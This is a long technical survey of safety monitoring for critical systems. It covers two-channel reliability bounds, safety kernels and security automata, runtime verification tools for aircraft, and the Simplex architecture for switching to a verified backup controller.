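Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which it is legitimate to multiply. They consider a complex channel A, which presumably contains faults, and a channel B so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain none. The argument goes as follows:

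1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail on it. This is true of a reactor with two shutdown systems if either can shut it down alone.
2. Channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability p.
3. Channel B is either perfect, which means that it will never fail on any demand, or imperfect. The probability that it is imperfect is q.
4. If B is perfect, the system cannot fail. A system failure therefore requires that A fails and that B is imperfect.
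5. Whether B is perfect does not depend on the demand. If p and q are known, a failure of A on one demand is no evidence about whether B is perfect, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p × q

If channel A fails on one demand in a thousand and there is one chance in a hundred that channel B is imperfect, the system's probability of failure on a given demand is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵. The true figure is probably lower, because even an imperfect B would handle some of the demands on which A fails.

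The last step assumes independence, which is much easier to justify here than it was for N-version programming. If A fails, the demand was probably difficult, so B is more likely to fail on it too. But a difficult demand cannot change whether B is perfect, because any fault in B was there before the demand arrived.

The figure of 10⁻⁵ is an average over two possibilities: either B is perfect and the system never fails, or B is imperfect and the system could fail as often as once in a thousand demands. Nobody knows which is true of the reactor in question.

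Rushby calls a program correct if it meets its requirements, and perfect if it meets the requirements it should have had. The train doors that closed on a passenger's hand at Hayes & Harlington met their requirement but were not perfect. Perfection concerns only the design, so engineers have to account separately for hardware failures such as a jammed valve.

### Where the two numbers come from

Testers can show with 99% confidence that channel A fails less than once in a thousand demands. By the same calculation as before, this takes about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure. Showing a failure probability below 10⁻⁵ for the whole system by testing alone would take about 460,000.

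No test of this kind can establish the second number. It reflects how strongly someone believes that the design has no dangerous faults, after seeing its proofs, reviews and tests. Rushby tries to estimate it for aircraft software developed to the most demanding level of DO-178B. In-flight incidents suggest that such software fails about once in 10 million hours. He also assumes that the extensive testing of complete aircraft would expose any software that failed more than about once in a thousand hours. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴. Rushby presents this estimate only as plausible, but if it is approximately right, 10⁻² is a modest claim for a simple channel that engineers have analysed thoroughly.

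The more serious difficulty is that an assessor is unsure of both numbers, usually for some of the same reasons. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues state in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that an assessor's beliefs about the two will not be independent. Suppose both channels rest on the same safety analysis. The assessor is 90% sure that the analysis is sound, in which case p is 10⁻⁴ and q is 10⁻³. If the analysis missed something, p is 0.0091 and q is 0.091. The averages are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻². But because p and q are high together, the average of their product is about 8 × 10⁻⁵, roughly eight times the product of their averages.

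Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for this with only one further number. This is the probability, c, of a mistake so basic that it undermines both channels. The cautious course is to assume that both would then fail on every demand. The bound becomes

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ c + (1 − c) × p × q

where p and q now describe the channels when there is no such mistake. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, take another route and derive bounds from the assessor's separate beliefs about each channel, at the price of a more pessimistic result.

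With the earlier values of p and q, a c of 10⁻⁴ raises the bound from 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A better proof of channel B would then hardly help, because reducing q from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ would lower the bound only to about 10⁻⁴. The engineers would do better to have a separate team repeat the safety analysis, or to make the second channel measure something different.

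## Which properties a monitor can enforce

A checking channel may be simple enough to be perfect, but there are some rules that no checker can enforce. Computer security researchers were the first to ask which rules those are. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share. For this purpose, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) introduced the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use protected data. Programs must be unable to bypass or tamper with the monitor, and it must be small enough for people to examine completely.

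Operating system designers put the reference monitor into a security kernel, a small program that controls what all other programs can access. They assume that an enemy wrote the rest of the software. If the kernel protects secrets even then, nobody has to verify the other software to know that the secrets are safe.

### From secrecy to safety

In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a kernel could guarantee safety in the same way. He concluded that a kernel can rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not, but cannot rule out faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should.

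The reason lies in what a kernel has to guarantee. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives Rushby's condition as

∀α ∈ op*: P(α)

Here op is the set of operations that the software can perform, inside or outside the kernel, op* is the set of all finite sequences of them, and P is the safety condition. P must hold after every sequence, however badly the software outside the kernel behaves. This includes the empty sequence, in which the software does nothing. "Conflicting signals are not both clear" is true after the empty sequence, and the kernel can keep it true by refusing any operation that would break it. No kernel of this kind can guarantee "The signal has cleared for the waiting train", because it is false after the empty sequence.

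Ammann specified such a kernel for traffic lights and sketched an implementation. A traffic-light controller's source code can exceed 10 megabytes, but the safety rules are short. If two directions conflict, at least one must show red. A light must show yellow for a set time before it turns red, and conflicting directions must then stay red for a set time before another light turns green.

Traffic lights already have a separate hardware unit that checks for conflicting signals and short delays, but it applies the same 2.6-second minimum everywhere. Suppose an engineer sets a junction to 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red, and a software error shortens the total from 6 seconds to 5. The hardware unit accepts this, but a kernel inside the controller can catch the error by comparing the total with the engineer's settings. However, the hardware unit can detect a short circuit that lights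 two greens despite correct commands, which the kernel cannot do because its guarantee covers only what it controls.

A junction that shows red in every direction all day satisfies all of these rules. Ammann says that a kernel does not address whether the controller does its job.

Wika and Knight's *A Safety Kernel Architecture* (1994) describes a kernel designed to run among software of unknown quality, drawing on their work with an experimental neurosurgical device. Engineers would fill in general classes of policy with the details of a particular device, and a translator would produce the kernel. Wika's *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* (1995) studied the surgical device and the University of Virginia's reactor, and found that a kernel could feasibly enforce a significant set of policies on how such devices operate. These feasibility studies did not measure how many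 accidents a kernel would prevent.

Safety engineers need more than a kernel. An overheating reactor, for example, must shut down within a set time. A kernel that only approves or refuses other programs' commands cannot guarantee this, because those programs may never send the shutdown command. A protection system can, because it reads the sensors and drops the control rods itself. In *Critical System Properties* (1993), Rushby notes that the security community developed kernels while the nuclear industry used protection systems.

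### Safety and liveness

"Safety" has a narrower meaning in logic than in engineering. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Leslie Lamport introduced this distinction in 1977. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave a definition of safety and the now standard definition of liveness.

They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops simply repeats its last state. A property P is the set of executions that satisfy it. P is a safety property if, for every infinite execution σ,

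σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ and β is any infinite continuation. In words, if an execution violates P, there is a point in it after which nothing that follows can put matters right. If a train's doors open on the move in the fortieth state, no later state can undo it.

P is a liveness property if

∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

where α is any finite execution. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation still satisfies P. Rushby discusses an example from aviation, the pumping of fuel between an aircraft's tanks. "The pumps eventually run" is a liveness property. After ten hours without pumping, they could still start in the eleventh, so nobody watching can ever say that the property has failed.

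Rushby's remedy is to add a deadline. "The pumps run at least once an hour" is a safety property, because once an hour passes without pumping, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Since most critical systems control something in real time, engineers can usually find a suitable deadline.

The related concept of monitorability concerns whether a monitor can reach any verdict at all. On a common definition, a property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some further finite sequence of events would settle whether it holds.

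| Property | Can a monitor report a violation? | Can a monitor confirm that the property holds? |
|---|---|---|
| The doors never open while the train moves | Yes, when they open | No |
| The pumps eventually run | No | Yes, when they start |
| The pumps run again and again, without end | No | No |
| The pumps run at least once an hour | Yes, after an hour without pumping | No |

The third property is not monitorable because, whatever the pumps have done so far, they may never run again or may run for ever.

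Many requirements mix safety and liveness. "The doors stay shut until the train reaches the platform, and it does reach the platform" forbids one event and demands another. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea fits in a few lines:

1. Let C be the set of executions whose every finite beginning could still continue into P. C contains P. It is a safety property, because any execution outside C has a beginning that no continuation can rescue.
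2. Let L contain P and everything outside C. The only executions in both C and L are those in P.
3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite beginning. If it can continue into P, that continuation is in L. If it can't, all its continuations lie outside C, so they are in L too.

For the train, a monitor can take charge of the doors, while engineers look for other evidence that the train will arrive.

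### What halting can achieve

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gave a general account of monitors that watch a program and halt it if its next step would break a rule. Rushby had already argued that such mechanisms can enforce safety but not liveness. Schneider considered that argument informal and tied to the operations of a kernel, and replaced it with one that covers any monitor of this type.

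His argument starts from the fact that a monitor observes a single execution. It can therefore enforce a rule only if each execution satisfies or breaks that rule on its own. This already excludes some rules about secrets. Whether a program's output reveals a password depends on what the output would have been with a different password, and that would be another execution.

The monitor also cannot observe future steps. If the execution so far breaks the rule, the monitor must reject it, even if later steps might have repaired it, because the program could stop before taking them. Finally, the monitor must reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

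A monitor cannot enforce a liveness property such as "the fuel pumps eventually run" by halting the control program. If it halts the program before the pumps have run, they never will, so the monitor itself causes the violation. If it lets the program continue, the program may idle forever.

Schneider describes enforceable rules with security automata. Such an automaton has a set of states, and transitions that say which steps are allowed in each state and which state comes next. If the program attempts a step for which there is no transition, the monitor halts it. His first example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file:

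| Current state | Step attempted | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| No file read (start) | Read a file | To "file read" |
| No file read (start) | Anything else | Stay |
| File read | Send a message | None, so the monitor halts the program |
| File read | Anything else | Stay |

A monitor can enforce the rule "do not send messages after reading a file". If a program sends a message, reads a file, does some arithmetic and tries to send another message, the monitor halts it before the second message is sent, even if that message has nothing to do with the file. This rule is stricter than "do not reveal the contents of files", which no monitor of this type can enforce exactly.

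The automaton works only if its definition of "send" covers every way the program can send a message. Schneider warns that there may be many, some buried deep inside the program.

### An enforceable rule that isn't

Schneider showed that a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it doesn't follow that it can enforce all of them. "The pumps run at least once an hour" is a safety property, and a monitor needs only a clock to check it, but halting the system cannot make the pumps run.

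Suppose 59 minutes have passed without pumping, and the rule is not yet broken. The monitor can halt the control program, but that does not start the pumps, and the rule is broken a minute later. Halting earlier would not help either. The monitor cannot prevent the violation, but it can report it to the crew, which may be very useful.

Schneider noticed this exception himself, in a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by halting the program, because time keeps passing and the wait continues. If the rule counted the program's steps instead of seconds, halting the program would stop the count and make the rule enforceable, but the person waiting would still not get the resource.

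Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned the exception into an exact theory. They divide events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Then they compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in until more than three ticks have passed.
- After a request, delivery must follow before a fourth tick.

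Both rules are safety properties. Only a login can break the login rule, and the monitor can refuse it. Under the delivery rule, an execution with a request and three ticks is still acceptable, because delivery could come in time. If the next event is a fourth tick, it breaks the rule, and the monitor could not have refused it.

Basin and colleagues prove that a halting monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. The rule must allow the system to do nothing at the start. A computer must be able to decide whether a given finite execution could still comply. And every violation must become irreparable at an event the monitor can prevent. A rule that requires an action at least once an hour fails the last condition.

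A rule may require a system that has failed to undo its earlier actions before it continues. A second failure during the undoing breaks the rule, so a monitor can enforce the rule only if it can prevent failures. If a rule is written as an automaton with finitely many states, a program can check whether a monitor can enforce it and, if so, construct the monitor. No algorithm can do this check for every rule that needs an unlimited stack to remember past events.

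### Monitors that insert and suppress

A monitor that can take its own actions, such as starting a pump, can enforce more properties than one that can only halt the program. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described such monitors as edit automata, which read each action the program attempts and can let it through, suppress it or insert other actions.

Suppose an online shop's program charges a customer's card and then orders the dispatch of the goods. The rule is that every charge is eventually followed by a dispatch. A halting monitor can't enforce this, because the program may crash after the charge. An edit automaton can, by suppressing the charge and recording it. When the program orders the dispatch, the automaton inserts the recorded charge and then lets the dispatch through. If the program crashes before that, the customer isn't charged. Every charge in the monitor's output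 is therefore followed by a dispatch, so the monitor has enforced a liveness property.

Schneider thought that letting a monitor replace a forbidden step with an acceptable one made no material difference to what it could enforce. That is reasonable if the monitor waits until the program attempts something forbidden. The edit automaton can enforce more because it intervenes earlier, holding back a charge that may turn out to be proper.

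Delaying the charge works because the program can continue without it. If the program needed to know whether the bank had accepted the card, it would get stuck. A monitor also cannot hold back an elevator command for ten seconds to see whether the manoeuvre ends well, because the aircraft will have moved by then.

Insertion is more useful in control systems. An edit automaton can enforce "a command goes out at least once an hour" by inserting a command to run the pumps after 59 minutes without one, but this does not guarantee that fuel moves. Rushby took his example from an Airbus A340 whose computer issued correct commands that never reached the pumps. An inserted command sent by the same route would also have been lost.

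### Shields

An edit automaton could enforce the rules for a traffic light by ignoring the controller and always showing red. In 2015, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shield synthesis, which also limits how much the enforcer can interfere with the controller. A shield sits between the controller and the machinery and corrects outputs that would break a rule. It changes as little as possible and returns control as soon as it can.

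A traffic-light controller, for example, handles two conflicting directions, north and east, under two rules: at least one light must be red, and a green light must show yellow for one step before it turns red. North is green and east is red when an error makes the controller command north to turn red and east to turn green.

The shield cannot turn north red yet, so it must keep east red. It can leave north green or turn it yellow. If it leaves north green, it will have to turn it yellow in the next step and overrule the controller again. If it turns north yellow now, it can follow the controller's order in the next step. The shield therefore turns north yellow now and interferes for only one step.

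A shield must also avoid states that break no rule yet but lead to a violation it cannot prevent. Designers find these states by working backwards:

1. Mark every state that breaks a rule.
2. Mark every other state in which some input from outside would leave the shield with no output that avoids the marked states.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.

A shield exists only if the starting state remains unmarked, in which case the shield can always choose an output that leads to another unmarked state. Suppose a third rule requires a green light for an emergency vehicle in the step after it requests one. If a vehicle from the north requests green in the same step that a vehicle from the east gets it, the shield must break one of the rules, because the east light has to turn yellow first. The designers would have to allow more time and decide which vehicle goes first.

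### Acting before the violation

The same backward calculation applies to physical motion, which a monitor cannot stop instantly. For example, suppose a train that must never pass a certain signal is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. Its braking distance is v²/2a, or 20²/(2 × 1) = 200 metres. If it is still travelling at that speed 150 metres from the signal, it has not broken the rule, but no command can stop it in time.

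The monitor therefore has to enforce a stricter rule that forbids the train from getting that close at that speed. If the monitor checks every half second and the brakes take two seconds to act, the train can travel another 50 metres before it begins to slow, so the monitor must order braking while the train is still at least 250 metres away.

Under Schneider's theory, this substitution is legitimate because ruling out more executions never breaks a safety property. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule therefore also enforces the original one. But the stricter rule, like the one automatic train protection enforces, also forbids some executions that would have been safe. The strictest rule would forbid every execution, so the train could not run at all.

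The calculation also depends on the brakes performing as the designers assumed. If wet rails halve the braking effect, the train needs 400 metres to stop after the initial 50 metres. A monitor that orders braking 250 metres from the signal will have followed its rule exactly, but the train will still pass the signal at about 14 metres per second.

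## Monitors generated from formal specifications

A programmer can write a monitor by hand, but checking a rule such as "the train has been stationary since the brake was applied" requires keeping track of past events, and a mistake in that code could leave passengers unprotected. Around 2000, researchers began to build tools that generate a monitor from a rule written in a formal logic. The first workshop in this new field, called runtime verification, took place in Paris in July 2001.

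### From every run to a single run

The Monitoring and Checking (MaC) project ran at the University of Pennsylvania from 1997 to 2002, funded by the US Office of Naval Research. In *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, Kannan, Kim and colleagues recall that proving properties of programs in advance was difficult, while monitoring looked practical but had no formal framework. They started from program checking, which exploits the fact that a result is often easier to check than to produce, as with the square root in a recovery block. Program checking suited programs that calculate one answer and stop, but a train controller keeps running, and no mathematical definition gives its correct output. The group therefore defined correctness in temporal logic, which model checkers already used and which has operators such as "always", "since" and "until".

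MaC has two specification languages. An engineer uses one to state which sequences of events are acceptable, and the other to state which variables and function calls in a particular program count as those events. If somebody rewrites the program, only the second specification has to change. The tool also uses this second specification to work out where to insert code that reports to the monitor. Kannan and colleagues now consider this separation one of the most important insights of the project.

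They are less happy with their decision to have their tool for Java programs send its reports to a separate monitor, which was meant to keep the program from waiting for each check. Packaging and sending the reports often took longer than checking them on the spot. A separate monitor also needs its own clock to check deadlines. If it gets the time only from the reports and the program that runs the fuel pumps hangs, the reports stop, and the monitor never detects that an hour has passed without pumping.

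Klaus Havelund, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, came to the same field by moving in stages to methods that cover less of a program's behaviour. He had worked on specification languages and with a theorem prover, and then on Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. NASA's model checkers could handle programs with a few million states but failed on large ones. In 2000 he met Grigore Roşu, who had just finished his doctorate, and they started Java PathExplorer, which analyses only the run it observes. In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, Havelund and Roşu counted on software engineers to accept less coverage in exchange for a method that works on large programs.

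A single run can reveal errors that did not happen in it. Suppose one part of a program locks the track data and then the signal data, while another part locks them in the opposite order. Nothing goes wrong if the two parts run one after the other, but if each takes its first lock at the same moment, each waits forever for the other. Java PathExplorer can detect this danger from the harmless run by drawing an arrow from each lock to any lock the program takes while holding it, and looking for a loop. Havelund and Roşu (2002) point out in *An Overview of the Runtime Verification Tool Java PathExplorer* that the user does not have to write a specification for this check. Some warnings are false, because a third lock may keep the two parts from ever overlapping.

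### One bit of memory

Consider the rule "if the doors are open, the train has been stationary since the brake was applied". Let d mean that the doors are open, a that the train is stationary, and b that the brake goes on in this step. The rule is then

d → (a since b)

"a since b" is true if b was true at some step and a has been true at every step after that. Checking this definition directly would require a record of the whole journey. Havelund and Roşu use a recurrence that looks back only one step:

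now = b or (a and previous)

"a since b" is true if the brake goes on in this step, or if it went on earlier and the train has been stationary ever since. In the second case, "a since b" was already true at the previous step and the train is still stationary. On the first step there is no previous value, so the monitor uses "false".

| Step | Brake goes on (b) | Stationary (a) | Doors open (d) | a since b | Rule |
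|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The train is moving | no | no | no | false | holds |
| 2. It has stopped, and the brake goes on | yes | yes | no | true | holds |
| 3. The doors open | no | yes | yes | true | holds |
| 4. The train rolls | no | no | yes | false | broken |
| 5. The train stops again | no | yes | yes | false | broken |

In step 5 the train is standing still with its doors open, and all three sensor readings are the same as in step 3. The monitor nevertheless reports a violation, because its single stored bit records that the brake has not been applied again since the train rolled.

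The monitor needs only that one bit, however long the journey lasts. For a longer rule, the tool lists all the parts of the formula and generates code that evaluates them from smallest to largest. The simplest version stores two bits for each part, which makes ten for this rule. An optimised version stores only one bit for each temporal operator. The time per step depends on the length of the rule, not the length of the run. Havelund and Roşu thought engineers could even build such monitors directly in hardware.

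Operators about the past suited both groups, since a violation of a safety property is always visible in what has already happened.

A monitor's memory use is no longer constant when a rule applies to an unlimited number of objects. To check that a program reads only files it has opened and not since closed, a monitor needs one bit for each file. Java PathExplorer could not express such rules. Later tools create a small monitor for each file and discard it when the program can no longer use the file.

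### Monitors for aircraft

Aircraft software makes further demands. A monitor must not run out of time or memory, and must not disturb the software it observes.

Copilot, a tool that NASA's Langley Research Center now develops with the software company Galois, dates from 2008. Its users describe a monitor in terms of streams, which are endless sequences with one value per step. The recurrence for "since" takes one line:

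since = brake || (stationary && ([False] ++ since))

The symbols `||` and `&&` mean "or" and "and". The expression `[False] ++ since` puts `False` at the front of the stream, which delays every other value by one step and so supplies the previous value at each step. Copilot translates such definitions into C code that uses fixed memory and a fixed time per step.

Tools such as MaC insert reporting code into the program they monitor. In an aircraft, this could disrupt the program's timing, and the regulator might require a new certification. Copilot monitors run separately and read the program's variables from shared memory at regular intervals, so they can miss short events. A monitor that reads a door switch every 10 milliseconds may not detect an opening that lasts 4 milliseconds. Goodloe says his team chooses the interval by analysis and experiment. This has worked well on operating systems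 with predictable scheduling, but he makes no strong claim about others.

In one early case study, Copilot monitors exchanged the readings of redundant sensors and took a majority vote so that the system could tolerate one Byzantine fault. The team injected faults and carried out test flights. The flights showed that generated monitors can work on board an aircraft, but did not show that they prevent accidents. Goodloe and colleagues say they never told flight safety officials that a monitor reduced an identified hazard.

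Copilot, which generates monitors from formal specifications, needed more work before it could be used routinely. Years of work by talented students had left its code disorganized. It also could not read the arrays and structures in which flight software keeps most of its data, so researchers had to write extra code by hand for every monitor. The team rewrote most of the tool, then took on a request from NASA engineers for monitors to help protect unmanned aircraft against unsafe mode changes and loss of separation from other aircraft. NASA treats such monitors as critical flight software, which its safety officials must approve. A companion tool, Ogma, generates the code that connects a monitor to the flight software, because a mistake in that code could end a mission.

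R2U2 can run its monitors as software or, without using the flight computer, on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Rozier and Schumann (2017) explain in *R2U2* that the FPGA version runs in parallel with the flight software and adds no overhead to it, because it creates no extra programs or threads. Engineers can load new rules between missions without redesigning the circuit. On the Swift, an unmanned aircraft that already had flight certification, R2U2 had to use a read-only connection to the data bus so that it could not send anything that might affect other equipment. The speed of such connections has been the main limit on what R2U2 can monitor.

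R2U2 also accepts rules about the future and gives two kinds of verdict on them. Suppose a rule requires a signal to stay on for two steps. If the signal is on at the first step, one observer reports "maybe" while another waits. If the signal is off at the second step, the waiting observer reports that the rule failed both from the first step and from the second. The regular "maybe" reports also show that the monitor is still working.

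A Bayesian network can use the monitors' verdicts to estimate the probability of each possible fault. Rozier and Schumann's example is a magnetometer, a sensor that measures magnetic fields, with five possible faults and six temporal rules to tell them apart. To see why several rules help, suppose the magnetometer is faulty on 1% of flights, and a rule raises an alarm on 90% of flights with a fault and 2% of those without. After one alarm, the probability of a fault is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or about 31%. If a second rule with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability rises to about 95%. This assumes that the two rules' errors are independent, which may not be true if they use the same sensor.

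RTLola, like Copilot, uses equations over streams, but its inputs can arrive at different times and rates. It suits rules about statistics such as the average difference between two sensors over the last ten seconds. Storing every reading from those ten seconds could take an unpredictable amount of memory. If the monitor updates the average once a second, it can instead store a subtotal and a count for each of the ten seconds, and drop the oldest pair at each update. Before the monitor runs, RTLola's tools calculate how much memory the specification needs.

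Researchers have tested RTLola with unmanned aircraft. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues from organizations including the German Aerospace Center and the air-taxi company Volocopter, applies it to ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. Because the broadcasts can be wrong or forged, an unmanned aircraft may steer automatically to avoid another aircraft only if a second sensor has confirmed the other's position. Every ten seconds, the monitor must check that the two sources agree to within 0.25 nautical miles in distance and 200 feet in altitude, using measurements taken at most 250 milliseconds apart.

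The allowed error in the direction to the other aircraft has to vary with distance. Torens and colleagues list six sources of position error, totalling 367 metres, or 0.2 nautical miles. At 14 nautical miles, this error changes the direction by only 0.8°, but at 1 nautical mile it can change it by arctan(0.2 / 0.8), or 14°. A fixed limit of 1° would therefore reject good data from nearby aircraft, while one of 14° would accept a false position more than three nautical miles to one side of a distant aircraft.

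### Who checks the monitor?

A tool that generates monitors is a complicated program, and an error in it could affect every monitor it produces. Copilot's developers first addressed this by generating random specifications, running each one both in a simple interpreter and as compiled C code, and comparing the results. These tests exposed several bugs and showed that the two versions could treat decimal numbers differently even though both followed the relevant standard.

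The engineers then added proofs. Copilot generates many small C functions, and for each one it also writes a statement of what the function should return, derived from the specification rather than from the generated code. Another tool, Frama-C, proves that the function returns it. A separate check found a division by zero caused by a badly chosen initial value. Frama-C also warned that the arithmetic could produce numbers too large for the computer to store. In a function that squares distances, the warning disappeared once the engineers added limits on the aircraft's position and velocity. The proof now assumes that those limits hold, so they may be worth monitoring too.

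A newer tool, CopilotVerifier, compares the whole monitor with its specification. It first proves that both start with the same stored values. It then proves that if both have the same stored values before a step and receive the same inputs, they have the same stored values afterwards and raise the same alarms. Together, these proofs show that the two agree at every step of every run. For the door rule, the only stored value is the previous value of "since", which starts as false in both. In 2024, Goodloe and colleagues were still working on how to present such a proof convincingly to an auditor. The proof also does not cover the machine code that a compiler produces from the C program. A compiler with its own correctness proof exists, but when Goodloe tried it in 2016, it did not support many of the processors his team used.

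None of this would reveal a mistake in the specification, and the door rule contains one. The rule is presumably meant to keep the doors shut while the train moves. But if the brake goes on while the train is moving with its doors open, b is true in that step, so "a since b" is true and the monitor reports that the rule holds. Copilot lets engineers state the rule's purpose as a theorem, "whenever the rule holds and the doors are open, the train is stationary", and have an automatic prover check it. The proof would fail because of this case.

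Redefining b as "the brake goes on while the train is stationary" fixes this. Then "a since b" can be true only if the train is stationary now, because b requires it in one half of the recurrence and a requires it in the other. The theorem holds, and the rule is right for a parking brake that the driver applies after stopping. But if the driver stops the train with the same brake and leaves it on, the new b is never true, and the monitor raises an alarm at every station. The theorem does not cover this problem, but engineers would find it by running the specification on an ordinary journey, which Copilot's interpreter lets them do before generating any code.

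Goodloe's team proved several theorems of this kind about a monitor that checks whether a planned manoeuvre will keep two aircraft at least five nautical miles apart. Suppose the aircraft are 13 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots along the line between them. To stay five nautical miles apart, they need a relative speed of at least 200 knots across that line. One theorem states that the monitor gives the same result if the two aircraft swap roles. Otherwise, one crew's monitor could accept a manoeuvre that the other's rejected. An automatic prover proved this theorem, but a few others involved continuous mathematics and needed a specialist to guide the proof.

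### What is worth monitoring

The easiest way to generate monitors for a program is from its existing written requirements, but Rushby thinks this would achieve little for flight-critical software, because such code rarely violates its detailed requirements. Developers test it until they have shown that every condition in every decision can change the outcome by itself. When the aircraft as a whole gets into trouble, each piece of software is usually still meeting its own requirements.

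Engines on an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe, with plenty of fuel in other tanks, because commands never reached the fuel pumps. Two computers managed the fuel. Both had known faults, and the system gave control to the one it rated healthier, which could not send data. The backup was designed to take over only if both computers reported that they had failed, so it stayed inactive. Rushby traces the incident to faulty requirements, so a monitor that checked the computers against those requirements would have found nothing wrong. A monitor with a rule from the aircraft's safety analysis, such as a minimum fuel level in the tanks that feed the engines, could have detected the problem using only the fuel gauges.

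Rushby's argument depends on how thoroughly developers have checked the software. Havelund and Roşu built their tool to find errors in ordinary programs, which are much more likely to violate detailed requirements. Kannan and colleagues at first wanted to monitor whatever they could not prove, but they have since moved closer to Rushby's view of safety-critical systems. An alarm about a broken safety property may come too late to help, so they recommend also monitoring the assumptions behind a design.

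Some assumptions are hard to check. In 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched up because a unit that measures the aircraft's motion was using data from a failed accelerometer. Its software relied on the assumption that at most one accelerometer would be faulty, but two were. Rushby thinks that a monitor could not have checked this assumption directly, because faulty components are not always detectable. Goodloe and Pike's account gives some reason to disagree. The maintenance computer had recorded the first failure four years earlier. The unit did not read that record when it started up, but it did detect the second failure. A monitor with access to both facts could have found that the assumption was false, although it would have had only about a second to act.

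Rushby suggests monitoring unwritten assumptions by recording how the program behaves in testing and reporting any departure from that behaviour in service. Automatically analysing the code would not replace testing, because the analysis would treat any mistake in the code as normal behaviour. A departure may be harmless, since testers never try everything, so he thinks logging it is often better than intervening.

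Learned components depend on a different kind of assumption, that the inputs in service come from the same distribution as the training data. A recurrence like the one for the train doors cannot test this, because a single unusual image does not show that the distribution has changed. Kannan and colleagues note that detecting such a change takes statistical methods, and that researchers do not yet know which statistical assumptions a monitor can check.

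## Switching from an untrusted controller to a verified one

If a controller receives inputs unlike any its developers tested, a monitor often cannot establish whether the controller is still working properly. The Simplex architecture avoids this question by having its monitor check only whether a simpler, verified controller could still keep the machine safe. The monitor switches to the verified controller before the machine reaches a state where that controller could no longer do so.

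Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. One of its first uses was upgrading control systems while they run. A plant that operates day and night can't easily stop for new software, which may contain mistakes that appear only on the real plant. With Simplex, the old controller stays ready and takes over if the new one brings the plant close to danger. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan presented the architecture for such upgrades in 1998, and Sha generalised it in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar concept for flight control from Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin, who called it run time assurance.

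### Sorting with an unverified program

Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two programs that sort a list. One is bubble sort, which compares neighbouring items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. It is slow but simple enough to verify. The other is fast but too complex to verify.

The system tries the fast program first. A small verified component lets this program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. A timer limits how long the program can take. If the result fails the check or the time runs out, the system sorts the items with bubble sort instead.

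For a thousand items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort can need 499,500. Checking the order alone is not enough, because a program that replaced every item with the number 1 would pass. With both precautions, the final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and it arrives no later than the time limit plus the time bubble sort needs.

Simplex is a recovery block with a good acceptance test, which controllers rarely have. If a controller orders a train to accelerate at 0.3 m/s², no simple test can establish that 0.3 is the right number. But Sha points out that the command is safe to carry out, right or wrong, if the simpler controller can still handle the resulting state. Simplex therefore rejects only commands that might lead to a state the simpler controller can't handle.

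### The recoverable region

A Simplex system has a primary controller, a verified backup controller and verified decision logic that chooses between them. The primary controller can be a person. In one of Sha's examples, a hospital patient presses a button for more morphine, and the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. It excludes states that break no rule yet but from which a violation can no longer be prevented. For example, a train that needs 200 metres to stop is outside the region if it is 150 metres from a signal it must not pass.

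Phan, Yang and colleagues give a switching rule with two conditions in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*. At each check, the decision logic considers every state the system could reach before the next check if the current controller stays in control. It switches if any of those states is unsafe, or if the system could be outside the recoverable region at the next check. The first condition is necessary because a fast robot could be on one side of a thin wall at one check and on the other side at the next.

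The proof that this keeps the system safe is short:

1. The system starts inside the recoverable region.
2. If the decision logic leaves the primary controller in charge, the system will still be inside the region at the next check, because the logic has just established this.
3. If the logic switches, the backup controller keeps the system inside the region, by the definition of the region.
4. The system is therefore inside the region at every check, and safe between checks.

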